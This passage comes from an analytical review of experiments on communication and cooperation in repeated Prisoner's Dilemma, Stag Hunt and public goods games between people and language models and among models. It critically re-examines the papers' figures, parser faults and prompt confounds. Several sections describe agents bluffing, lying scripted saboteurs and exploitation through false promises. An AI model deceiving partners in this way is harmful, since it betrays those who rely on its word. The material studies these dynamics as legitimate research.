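The clearest change is in the share of people who always defected against the model (first row), which fell from an estimated 40 per cent without chat to almost nobody with it. This fits the theory that talk helps players choose among equilibria. With these payoffs, grim trigger is a better choice than permanent defection only if a player thinks there is at least a 27 per cent chance that the other player is using grim trigger. A short chat could easily raise someone's estimate above that threshold.

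Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with the model. The evidence for this is weaker. If nobody defects, someone who always cooperates makes the same choices as someone playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Only rounds that follow a defection can distinguish these rules, and they made up 16 per cent of the rounds in each of the two groups that chatted with the model. Many people who appear to cooperate unconditionally may therefore never have had a defection to punish. The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the difference in unconditional cooperation is not (p = 0.062).

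Tit-for-tat also describes the model's own play best in every treatment, with an estimated share of 90 per cent without chat, 47 per cent with one chat and 64 per cent with chat every round. Anwar and Georgalos think these shares differ because the model responds to its partners, who played differently across treatments, and not because it changed its strategy.

### Who defects first, and who keeps their word

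Cooperation broke down in 64 per cent of the supergames without chat, 27 per cent of those with one chat and 32 per cent of those with chat every round. The person defected first in 99.6, 82 and 95 per cent of these breakdowns, respectively. The 54 participants played 378 supergames against the model without chat, so by these percentages the model defected first in only one.

The model punished defection more harshly than people did. Without chat, it almost always punished a defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds, and often continued until the supergame ended. People punished less often, and for an average of about 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. When they could chat every round, they left about two thirds of defections unpunished.

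Anwar and Georgalos report that players usually kept their promises to cooperate but often bluffed about punishment. They sorted the messages with a codebook and compared them with the moves that followed. Players who had offered to cooperate if their partner did, and whose partner had not just defected, cooperated 94 per cent of the time when they chatted once and 98 per cent when they chatted every round. Players who had threatened punishment defected in only half of the 108 cases in which their partner had defected in the previous round.

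But these figures combine people with GPT-5.2, which wrote most of the relevant messages, so the percentages mainly describe the model. With chat every round, GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats and about 510 of the 520 conditional offers to cooperate. The people in that treatment stated only 26 rules of any kind and followed 22 of them in the next round.

The 50 per cent figure is also an uncertain measure of bluffing. Suppose a person defects and the model replies, "If you choose B again, I will choose B too." If the model then cooperates, it has not contradicted its message, because the person has not yet defected again. The comparison would still count this as an unfulfilled threat because the person defected in the previous round, so some of the apparent bluffs may have been offers of a second chance.

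Promises between people were less informative. People who had made a commitment to another person cooperated in the next round 85 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for those who had written a message without one. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so a partner could learn little more from a promise than from an ordinary message.

### What changes when both players are models

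The coordinating role of talk should carry over most easily to games between language models, because it requires only that each player's message affects what the other expects and that the messages bear some relation to later moves. GPT-5.2 met the second condition when it offered to cooperate. The listeners in this experiment were people, so it did not test whether another model would believe those offers.

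Talk may not be able to increase cooperation between models that already start by cooperating. Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 to 100 per cent of first rounds, depending on the supergame. Two copies that cooperated in the first round and then played tit-for-tat would cooperate until the end. If messages made no difference between them, that would not show that they ignored the messages. To test whether models ignore messages, experimenters need a model, a prompt or a set of payoffs that produces less cooperation without them. The gain of 35 points in the human experiment came from people who would otherwise have defected, so it does not predict the gain for two models.

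Guilt may explain why people keep promises they would gain by breaking, but experimenters can't assume that a model feels guilt. A model might keep a promise because training has made honesty or consistency more likely, or because the promise is still in its prompt. Similar rates of promise-keeping in people and models would not show that they keep promises for the same reason.

Human participants and models also have different incentives. A participant who defected against a cooperator gained 7 points, worth 56 pence if the program drew that supergame for payment. A model receives no money, and points matter to it only as far as its training and prompt make it pursue them. If it cooperates when defecting would earn it more points, it may be keeping its promise or giving little weight to the score.

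Human participants also learn from one supergame to the next, as the rise in cooperation without chat shows. GPT-5.2 could not do this because the program erased its history between supergames, and most experiments with two models also start each game without any record of earlier ones. In these experiments, experience from earlier games cannot make up for the lack of talk, the way it partly did for people. Experimenters could include earlier games in the prompt, but this would add more text that might influence the next move.

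Models also write differently from people. People paired with other people typically wrote two words at a time, and only 3 per cent of their contributions stated a rule for future rounds. GPT-5.2 stated such a rule before 98 per cent of supergames, and the people chatting with it did so before 21 per cent. Two copies of GPT-5.2 would probably state their plans much more explicitly than two people do, which would give them more to agree on.

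## Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between models, with and without messages

GPT-5.2 cooperated so often in the first round against people that two copies of it might well cooperate throughout a game without messages. Other models defect from the first round. How much messages can increase cooperation between two models therefore depends on how they play without them, which differs greatly between developers and even between versions of the same product.

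### How models play in silence

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three public goods games and three other group problems. The models played each Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds, a number stated in the prompt, and could not send messages. Neutral letters stood for the moves. The letters changed between games and their order changed between rounds, so a preference for one letter or for the first option cannot explain the results.

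Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso's opening chart labels these as Prisoner's Dilemma rates, but according to the supplementary tables they are averages over all ten cooperation games.

OpenAI's Mini models cooperated less with each generation, in 50.3 per cent of rounds for GPT-4o, 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5. Google's Flash models cooperated more with each generation, rising from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent in 2.5 and 56.8 per cent in 3. Affonso reports a 33-fold fall for OpenAI, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The fall within the Mini line is eightfold, which is still large enough that a company upgrading its agent could get one that plays very differently.

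Comparisons between cheap and expensive models are less reliable. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Nine costlier models played only the fixed strategies, once each per game. The four larger Claude models cooperated in 69 to 71.5 per cent of rounds and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 40 per cent, which Affonso attributes to model tier. But in 72 per cent of the later rounds, Opus 4.6 faced a partner that had just cooperated, compared with only 50 per cent for Haiku. If Haiku's partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, and Haiku had responded to each move at the same rates, it would have cooperated in about 51 per cent of those rounds instead of 37. Different opponents may therefore explain a good part of the gap.

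Affonso also measured how models respond to their partner's last move. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after the partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after the partner defected. The figures were 83.6 and 0.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, and 2.1 and 1.0 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso likens the Claude models to tit-for-tat and calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, close to grim trigger. These figures cannot distinguish the two strategies, because both defect right after a defection and differ only once the partner has gone back to cooperating.

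*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a short post about a tournament of more than 100 models, reports that larger models in a series defect less than smaller ones. It attributes the high rating of GLM-4.5, a cooperative model, partly to persuasion. The post gives only summary findings, so it is weak evidence about the effects of either model size or talking.

### What happens in the last round

Because Affonso's prompts stated the number of rounds, backward induction predicts defection from start to finish. The models differed in how far they followed it:

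| Cooperation without messages | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In earlier experiments that Affonso cites, people typically still cooperated 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a round they knew was the last. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but also says it may simply not apply backward induction here. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. A model that copies its partner's last move and ignores the round number would also cooperate about as often in round 10 as in round 9.

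Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating only in round 10, the last round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. This did not lower its score against fixed strategies, none of which is designed to account for the last round. If two copies played this way, each would lose the reward for mutual cooperation in that round.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, also report a shift towards defection at the end of games without messages. They used three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, in ten-round games. However, their description of the Prisoner's Dilemma is inconsistent. They present the game's numbers as payoffs, but the move they call defection is tempting only if the numbers are penalties.

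If messages raised Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation in the last round above zero, their effect would go beyond coordinating two players who maximise points. Researchers would have to report that round separately to find such an effect, because even a change from no cooperation to full cooperation in round 10 moves a ten-round average by only 10 percentage points.

### When there is no room for improvement

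Some models cooperate almost all the time without messages. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* had five small open models play 100 rounds with a fixed partner. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, Gemma 7B in 93 per cent and Phi Mini MoE in 28 per cent. People in the benchmark experiment cooperated in 56 per cent of rounds.

Qwen already cooperated in every round, so messages could not raise its cooperation rate. They could raise Gemma's by at most 7 percentage points and Phi's by up to 72. Averaging Qwen's and Phi's results would halve any gain that Phi made. Qwen's perfect record does not show that the two players had reached an understanding, because Qwen also cooperated in every round when told that its partner would keep changing. The prompt always listed the cooperative move first, so a habit of choosing the first option would have produced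 the same record.

Larger models can reach the same limit at the start of a game. All four larger Claude models that Affonso tested cooperated in every first round, so an opening message could not have raised cooperation there. Messages might still help later in the game, because these models cooperated less than 9 per cent of the time after a partner's defection. A single defection between two copies of the same model could therefore set off a run of defections, which an apology might end.

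Harsher payoffs, a stated number of rounds or instructions to be selfish can lower cooperation enough for messages to raise it, but each changes what the experiment measures. If messages increase cooperation among agents told to be selfish, this shows that talk can overcome the instruction, but the same model may not show that increase without it.

### Turning messages on

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, built a program that runs games between models from a configuration file. The file sets the model, language, payoffs, personalities and number of rounds, and one further setting turns messages on or off. They left messages off in their first experiments. In July 2025, Buscemi and colleagues ran the comparison, using GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. (Their table gives the version of the OpenAI model as "gpt-4", which is OpenAI's name for an older model, so it is uncertain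 which of the two played.)

The agents played in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. Each agent's prompt described it as cooperative or selfish but did not reveal its partner's personality. Games lasted one round or ten, and the prompt either stated the number or left it out. With three sets of payoffs and ten repetitions of every combination, this came to 4,320 games, half with messages.

Llama 4 Maverick did better with messages in Arabic and in most of the English settings, where the improvement was larger. It did worse with messages in Vietnamese, and GPT-4o did slightly worse with them in all three languages. Buscemi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that in the Prisoner's Dilemma "communication fosters cooperation and improves outcomes". Their results support this only for Llama in Arabic and English. Llama's penalties were lower in Vietnamese than in the other languages, which left less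 room for improvement but cannot explain why messages raised them.

Over ten rounds, Llama without messages defected more after the first round. With messages, it cooperated more steadily, so talking seems to have helped sustain cooperation. GPT-4o defected more as the game went on, and messages made little difference. Buscemi and colleagues show these results in charts and give no cooperation rates in the text, so it is hard to say how large the effect of messages was.

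Their main measure is the sum of the two agents' penalties, which is an imperfect guide to cooperation. The payoffs give these totals for each round:

| Payoff version | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Mild | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Harsh | 10 | 10 | 16 |

In the harsh version, a pair's total is the same whether one agent exploits the other or both cooperate. In all three versions, the total is lower when one agent exploits the other than when both defect. A false promise that persuades only the listener to cooperate would therefore count as an improvement. The main charts do not separate the three versions, so some of Llama's gain could have come from agents that trusted a partner and were exploited.

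In Arabic, Llama also improved in single-round games. Messages should make no difference there between players who only maximise points, but these agents were told to be cooperative or selfish, and a cooperative agent may well keep its word even when breaking it would score better. Pairs with a selfish agent tended to have higher penalties, especially when they exchanged messages in English or Vietnamese. The selfish agents may have used messages to exploit their partners, but the totals are not enough to confirm this.

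The design could also have shown whether talk matters more when the models do not know which round is last, but Buscemi and colleagues mainly discuss how knowing the number of rounds affected message length. In repeated games in English, Llama wrote slightly longer messages when the prompt stated the number of rounds and GPT-4o wrote slightly shorter ones, though longer messages do not necessarily mean more cooperation.

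Talk had a different effect in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to match but prefer different options. If both choose A, one gets 10 and the other 7, and if both choose B, the rewards are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Without messages, GPT-4o pairs mismatched almost every time at first and reached moderate agreement over ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and stayed below that level. Llama pairs improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them.

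This is surprising, because an announcement in this game is self-committing, like Susan's message about the restaurant. Perhaps the messages did not settle which player should give way. Two copies of a model mismatch if both choose their own favourite or both choose the other's. Buscemi and colleagues analysed the length of the messages and their most common words, but these measures cannot test this explanation. They also ran only a third as many games as for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the results are unstable. In Vietnamese, Llama earned at least as much with messages as without.

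### Empty answers recorded as defections

In February 2026, Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran 400 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas among seven models, as part of a set of 1,855 games reported in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). The models could write to each other in ordinary language before every decision. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompt showed the current round number but not when the game would end.

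The models cooperated in about 89 to 95 per cent of the rounds in which they gave a valid answer. But Pechon-Elkins and Chun describe no version of the game without messages. Their control is a sealed-bid auction meant to measure general strategic skill, so it does not show how much, if at all, the messages affected cooperation.

These rates come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version described Kimi K2 Thinking as a sophisticated player that timed its defections. Its cooperation appeared to fall from 77 per cent to 5 per cent over the game, and it beat the other six models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun then checked the raw transcripts and found that most of these defections had not happened.

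The program limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), including any reasoning before the visible answer. Kimi K2 often used all its tokens on reasoning and returned an empty answer. The parser, which extracts the move from each answer, recorded these empty answers as defections without reporting an error. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 decisions, or 78 per cent. Because its partners mostly cooperated, the false defections also earned it high scores.

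The missing answers became more common as the game went on and the history in the prompt grew:

| Rounds | Valid answers, all models | Cooperation in valid answers | With empty answers as defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,518 of 1,600 | 94.5% | 89.7% |
| 5–6 | 1,398 of 1,600 | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| 9–10 | 1,361 of 1,600 | 89.4% | 76.1% |
| 11–15 | 3,397 of 4,000 | 89.5% | 76.0% |

The last column looks like a steady breakdown of cooperation, but most of the decline comes from the parser.

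The same limit distorted the results of the other games. In a bluffing game, the parser replaced empty answers with the lowest possible claim, which made models that had not answered look honest. It did this for 99.5 per cent of Kimi K2's moves and 86 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's. In the auction, the parser entered the bid that theory recommends, so a model that returned nothing seemed to bid perfectly. In a game where two players try to write the same word, the parser recorded fragments of unfinished answers as moves.

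Pechon-Elkins and Chun also corrected their description of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They had said that the game had a random length with a known maximum, and had compared the results with backward induction. They withdrew the comparison because the program always ran 15 rounds and hid this from the players. They also corrected the equilibrium for the bluffing game, which they had calculated from payoffs that the program did not use. In the correct equilibrium, players with low values bluff two thirds of the time, rather than the 34 per cent first reported.

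A separate fault in the analysis had turned missing data into zeros, which made it seem that rewording the prompt stopped models from bluffing. In the transcripts, GPT-4o Mini bluffed about 8 per cent of the time with the original wording and 65 to 67 per cent with the two rewordings, while Claude Haiku stayed near 59 per cent. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also withdrew Kimi K2's profile, and they withdrew a reported trade-off between two skills they measured because only four models had enough valid answers to test it.

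They now count a move only if it matches the one they can recover from the raw answer. This removes the invented defections, but partners saw those defections in the history and may have retaliated. The cooperation rate between models that all gave real answers may therefore be higher than the rate among the valid answers.

### How missing answers can distort the effect of talk

The same fault could hide a real effect of messages. Suppose a model cooperates in 80 per cent of rounds without messages and 90 per cent with them. Messages make the prompt longer and give the model more to reason about, so they might also raise the share of empty answers from 2 to 15 per cent. If the parser records empty answers as defections, the measured cooperation rates become 78.4 per cent without messages and 76.5 per cent with them, so a gain of 10 points looks like a loss of about 2.

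Counting empty answers as defections could also create an effect where none exists. Suppose the model cooperates in 80 per cent of the rounds it answers, with or without messages, but writing a message first leaves it with less to work out when it chooses a move. It might then give more empty answers in the silent games. If 15 per cent of answers were empty in silent games and 2 per cent in games with messages, the recorded cooperation rates would be 68 and 78.4 per cent, and messages would appear to add about 10 percentage points.

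Removing empty answers does not fully solve the problem, because partners may already have responded to them. Removing whole games removes those responses too, but favours games in which the model reasoned briefly. Preventing the fault with a higher token limit is better, as is asking again after an invalid answer, which *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* did. Affonso allowed 4,096 tokens, or 16,384 for models set to reason at length, and excluded games with unreadable answers, which made up less than 1 per cent. GPT-5 Nano's very low cooperation rate is therefore unlikely to have the same cause as Kimi K2's. An experiment on talk should report the share of empty answers separately for games with and without messages.

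### The same models with and without talk

Six of the seven models that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested also appear in Affonso's silent games, which gives a rough comparison. With messages, all six cooperated in 85 to 99.5 per cent of rounds. In Affonso's games they cooperated much less, even when their partner had just cooperated:

| Cooperation in Affonso's silent games | All rounds | After the partner cooperated |
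|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 10.5% |

If talk caused the whole difference, its effect on GPT-5 Mini would be more than 70 points, about twice the gain that people made from one chat with GPT-5.2. But the two experiments differ in other ways. Affonso stated the number of rounds, included other games in the averages, and had the models face fixed strategies, some of which always defect. Hiding the number of rounds might have raised cooperation even without messages.

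There is little direct evidence on free conversation between models in this game. Buscemi and colleagues compared games with and without messages, but they tested only two models, with assigned personalities. Lorè and colleagues made the comparison in 2026 with single-sentence messages. To separate the effect of messages from the effect of knowing when the game ends, researchers could run the same models with the same prompts in four conditions, with and without messages and with the last round stated or hidden. GPT-5 Mini would be a good candidate because its cooperation rate without messages could rise a lot. If it cooperated in 85 per cent of rounds without messages once the prompt hid the game's length, knowing the length would explain most of the difference. If it still defected, messages would be the more likely cause.

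## Stag Hunt between models, with honest and dishonest speakers

Madmoun and Lahlou had the same four models play the Stag Hunt with and without one-word messages, a comparison rarely made for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. In this game, a successful stag hunt needs all four players and gives each of them 10 points, while choosing hare guarantees a player 3.

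### One word before each hunt

| Share of choices that were stag | Without messages | With one word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs of related models | 52.2% | 100% |

In the mixed groups, no model chose stag in any round without messages, but with messages 96.7 per cent of choices were stag. A single hare choice makes the hunt fail for the whole group, so the share of hunts that failed may have been higher than the 3.3 per cent of choices that were hare. If every hare choice fell in a different round, about 13 per cent of the hunts failed.

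Earlier figures for the same experiment were half as large. The abstract that Madmoun and Lahlou published in conference proceedings in March 2026 gives 48.3 per cent for mixed groups with messages, and an earlier table gives 50 per cent for the related pairs. The payoffs support the larger figures. With messages, each player in the related pairs earned exactly 30 points in every game. The games lasted three rounds, according to the appendix, so players could earn 30 points only if all four hunted stag in every round. The older calculation may have counted each one-word message as a move other than stag, which would halve the rate exactly.

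Without messages, players in the related pairs averaged 17.9 points, with a standard deviation of 11.8. A player scores 30 in a game where everyone hunts stag and 9 in one where everyone hunts hare, so the wide spread suggests that in many games the players either all hunted stag or all hunted hare. Madmoun and Lahlou suspect that models from the same family share habits that help them coordinate.

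Identical models can do even better. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B played 20 rounds without messages. Each player got 12 for hunting hare, and 20 for hunting stag only if all ten did so. If the other nine choose independently, stag is the better choice only when each of them is more than about 94 per cent likely to hunt it. The copies still settled on stag, whether or not they could see individual players' past moves. Talking would have added almost nothing in those groups, so the jump from 0 to 96.7 per cent probably depends on having four different models.

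Some of the gain with messages may come from the instructions, which also differed between the prompts. Madmoun and Lahlou told the models without messages to consider "the risk of coordination failure". They told the models with messages to send a word that would help them coordinate, and then to consider whether the others' words signalled an intent to cooperate. Only the prompt without messages stated a number of rounds. Experimenters could check the effect of the instructions by asking the models to write a word and then not delivering it.

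Madmoun and Lahlou call this experiment a pilot and do not state how many games they ran. The 96.7 per cent rate could be 58 of 60 choices, from five games, or 348 of 360, from thirty. The difference from zero is too large to be chance in either case, but five games would be too few to estimate reliably how often the method fails.

The word "stag" made up 73 per cent of messages in cooperative rounds. Some models first tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", and Madmoun and Lahlou think these words worked less well because they do not name a move. The experiment shows that models can coordinate with a one-word signal, but it does not show what they would do with a free-form message.

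### When more cooperation pays less

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested talk in a public goods game with four players. In each round, each player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the four. Players then see the contributions and can punish each other, spending one token for every three that the target loses.

At the low multiplier of 1.6, each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. The contributor loses 0.6 tokens, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Talk raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the tokens, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5. At the high multiplier of 4.0, talk raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent, and payoffs also rose.

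Under these rules, only punishment can explain the lower payoffs with talk, since higher contributions should have raised them. Before punishment, each player earns 20 tokens a round if the group contributes nothing and 32 if it contributes everything. The average is therefore 25.8 at the 48 per cent contributed without talk and 28.5 at the 71 per cent contributed with it, or about 258 and 285 over ten rounds. When a player spends three tokens to punish another, the two together lose twelve, as much as one player gains when the whole group moves from contributing nothing to contributing everything. If all the games lasted ten rounds, the average player must have spent about 1.8 tokens a round on punishment without talk and 3.9 with it. Talk may have created expectations, and players may then have punished each other for not meeting them.

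A simpler explanation is that the games with talk were shorter. Madmoun and Lahlou ran a further check with three OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and o1-preview, using the public goods game at the high multiplier, so it doesn't directly test the Stag Hunt. With talk, cooperation rose from 0 to 100 per cent and average payoffs rose from 192.1 to 480.0. A player can earn at most 20 tokens a round if nobody contributes, so a payoff of 192.1 requires about ten rounds. Each player earns 80 a round if everybody contributes everything, so reaching 480 takes exactly six rounds. The stated length is ten rounds, but a six-round public goods game also appears in the paper's sample transcripts.

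If the low-multiplier games had the same lengths, payoffs per round rose with talk, from 18.4 to 21.3, and punishment stayed at about 1.8 tokens per player per round. The reported loss would then arise because the totals with talk cover fewer rounds. The published totals fit either explanation, so they are weak evidence that talk made these models worse off, even though punishment could have that effect.

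The high multiplier also removes the social dilemma. With four players and a multiplier of 4.0, each contributed token returns exactly one token to the contributor and gives one to every other player. A selfish player therefore has no reason to break a promise to contribute, which makes this version a poor test of talk in such dilemmas.

The main experiment in the same paper shows that text in the prompt can also reduce cooperation. Before the low-multiplier game, some models played shorter games, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote lessons from the results for their later prompts. In one lesson, it wrote that defecting from the first round was the dominant strategy. Models that went through the full series of games earned an average of 153.6 tokens, while models that started fresh earned 211.7 (about 30 games in each condition). DeepSeek cited the lessons when it decided to contribute nothing, although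 the new game was longer and allowed punishment.

### One liar in a hunt that needs everyone

All the speakers in Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt were models trying to score points. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) replaced one or two of these models with a script that always writes "stag" and then hunts hare. Engineers call a component Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. The term comes from a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors.

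The script makes the experiment closer to a test of sabotage or malfunction than of selfishness. A selfish player would have no motive to lie in this game and would earn more by joining the others.

One liar can be enough to make honest players stop hunting stag. Suppose all four players write "stag", and an honest player believes each of the other three messages with a probability of 0.9. It then puts the chance that all three hunt stag at 0.73, so it expects 7.3 points from stag and 3 from hare. The honest players hunt stag but get nothing, because Player 2 has lied. In the next round, everyone writes "stag" again. Even if an honest player is certain that the other two will hunt stag, hare is the better move once it puts the chance that Player 2 will keep its word below 0.3.

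Average trust is misleading here. With probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.25, the average is 0.75, which is above the 0.67 that would be enough if the partners were equally reliable, but the hunt would succeed only one time in four. The honest players also know that the others saw the lie, so they have reason to doubt each other.

El Mir and colleagues ran 20 games of five rounds in each condition, first with the four models that Madmoun and Lahlou had used. Every player saw all earlier messages, moves and payoffs. The table shows how often the players other than the script hunted stag:

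| Players hunting stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scripted liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One who always hunts hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two who always hunt hare | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One who hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

When one player is scripted to always lie, no hunt can succeed, so the reported group success rate of zero follows from the rules. The other players' reactions are more informative. El Mir and colleagues write that half of them continue to cooperate after they detect the betrayal, but that average includes the first round, before anyone had lied. The average over the remaining four rounds is 38 per cent. Even without a scripted liar, the cooperation rate gradually fell, and all four players hunted stag together in only 77 per cent of rounds.

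When the liar hunted hare half the time, the three honest players could still have averaged 5 points a round by always hunting stag, more than the 3 they could get from hare. For stag to do at least as well as hare, each of them needed the other two to hunt stag together at least 60 per cent of the time, or about 77 per cent each if they chose independently. By the second round the honest players were hunting stag only 62 per cent of the time, and from then on hare was the safer choice. The group succeeded in 12 per cent of rounds, although the liar's own moves would have allowed about 50 per cent. Most of the lost hunts therefore came from the honest players' doubts. The liar averaged 2.64 points and the others 2.37. El Mir and colleagues describe this gap as an 11 per cent premium, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

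The models responded differently to a constant liar. In the first set of games, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare in all 32 cases where they faced one, while Qwen and Llama did so in 5 of 28. The models that switched earned 2.42 points a round, close to the 2.4 that a player gets by losing one round and hunting hare in the other four. Those that kept trying for stag earned 0.45. In a separate two-player test, Qwen's partner wrote "stag" and hunted hare every time, yet Qwen did not switch permanently in any of 11 games. After four failed hunts in one four-player game, Qwen wrote that the repeated cooperative messages might mean trust was growing. Such a model gives messages too much weight relative to past moves.

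El Mir and colleagues call these two stable behavioral types, and they worry that training models to be cooperative makes them easy to exploit. But the types are less stable than this description implies. GPT-4o switched permanently in all 27 four-player cases, including some in which it hunted hare from the start, but in only 10 of 27 when the group had five or six players. In the first round of one game, it justified hunting hare by noting that the others had capitalised "stag" differently. The two types also nearly disappeared when El Mir and colleagues reworded the prompt.

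### Who hears whom

That change came in a test of communication networks that had no scripted liar. In a ring, each player sees two neighbours' messages. In a star, a central player sees every message and the others see only the central player's. El Mir and colleagues told the players about the restriction in some games and hid it in others.

| Rounds in which all four hunted stag | Players told what they can see | Players not told |
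|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees every message | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

Missing messages did little harm when the players did not know that any were missing. El Mir and colleagues conclude that models start to treat unseen players as a risk once a prompt mentions them, and warn developers that describing a network to its agents can undermine coordination.

Part of the gap comes from other changes to the prompt. The version that described the restriction also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The version that hid it removed the number of players and filtered the history of moves, so a player could not see what its unseen partners had done in earlier rounds. The wording matters, because success differed by 30 percentage points even in the top row, where all players saw every message. The first column gives a better comparison, since the question about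 safety is the same throughout. Success there falls from 70 to 5 per cent in the ring, so knowing that some messages are hidden still has a large effect.

El Mir and colleagues also put a liar into the star, with the players told about the restriction. Without a liar, players in this star hunted stag 24 per cent of the time. With one, honest players hunted stag 28 per cent of the time when the liar was at the edge and 13 per cent when it was in the centre. The liar therefore seems to have made things worse only in the centre, where its message was the only one the others could see, although El Mir and colleagues conclude more generally that the restriction and the lying multiply each other's effects.

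### When the record shows a different move

Players in these games saw an accurate history of moves, so they could catch a liar by comparing its words with its moves. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a program changes a player's move before the others see it.

The players speak in a fixed order. Each reports a move, a level of confidence and a one-sentence justification, and the next player reads all of this before choosing. The reported move is the player's actual move, so the game has no separate stage for promises. For some players, the program secretly swaps stag and hare and has the same model write a justification for the new move. The swapped move appears in the record and determines the points. Nobody learns which players' moves the program has swapped.

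This differs from lying. The player chose stag, but the program records and counts the move as hare. Later players see what looks like an ordinary defection, with no broken promise to detect.

Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with each group made up of copies of a single model. In their main setting, five players play one to four rounds, and the hunt succeeds if at least three of them hunt stag. A player who hunts stag gets 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 otherwise, while a player who hunts hare always gets 2. A player should hunt stag if it thinks there is at least an even chance that two or more of the other four will. If those four choose independently, that requires each of them to hunt stag only about 39 per cent of the time. If all five players had to hunt stag for the hunt to succeed, the figure would be 84 per cent.

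The lower requirement also lets the hunt succeed despite some swapped moves. If everyone chooses stag and the program swaps one or two moves, at least three stag hunters remain, which is enough. If it swaps three, the hunt fails even though everyone chose stag.

| Players with swapped moves | At least three chose stag | At least three stag moves counted |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 97.2% | 97.2% |
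| Four of five | 77.8% | 12.3% |

The last column's apparent collapse in coordination is mostly due to the program turning successful choices into failed hunts. The players' own choices changed much less. With four players altered, unaltered players earned an average of 1.44 points a round. They would have earned 3.03 if the program had carried out everyone's choices, and could have earned 2 by hunting hare.

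The visible record seems to influence what models choose. A player was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier reports it could see were stag than when none were. Liu and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. Every game in their main setting had at least one altered player, so they cannot measure how much the false record reduced cooperation. They also did not isolate the effect of misinformation, which would require games where the record was false but the original moves still counted.

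To test whether models respond to how reliable each player is, Liu and colleagues compared the models' choices with three rules. A rule that counts the reports visible in the current round matched 82.9 per cent of choices. Also using information from earlier rounds raised the match to 84.6 per cent, and giving more weight to players whose past reports had matched the group's outcome raised it only to 85.0 per cent. This last gain is little evidence that the models kept track of whom to believe. The rates are also hard to judge on their own, because a rule that always predicts stag would do well in any group that mostly hunts stag.

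The prompt made cooperation easier than in the other experiments. It included instructions for players to help the group reach the best equilibrium and to consider whether they trusted the others' reports. Players who spoke late could also see most of the moves before choosing, which removed much of the uncertainty that makes a Stag Hunt difficult.

### Does talk work best when interests align?

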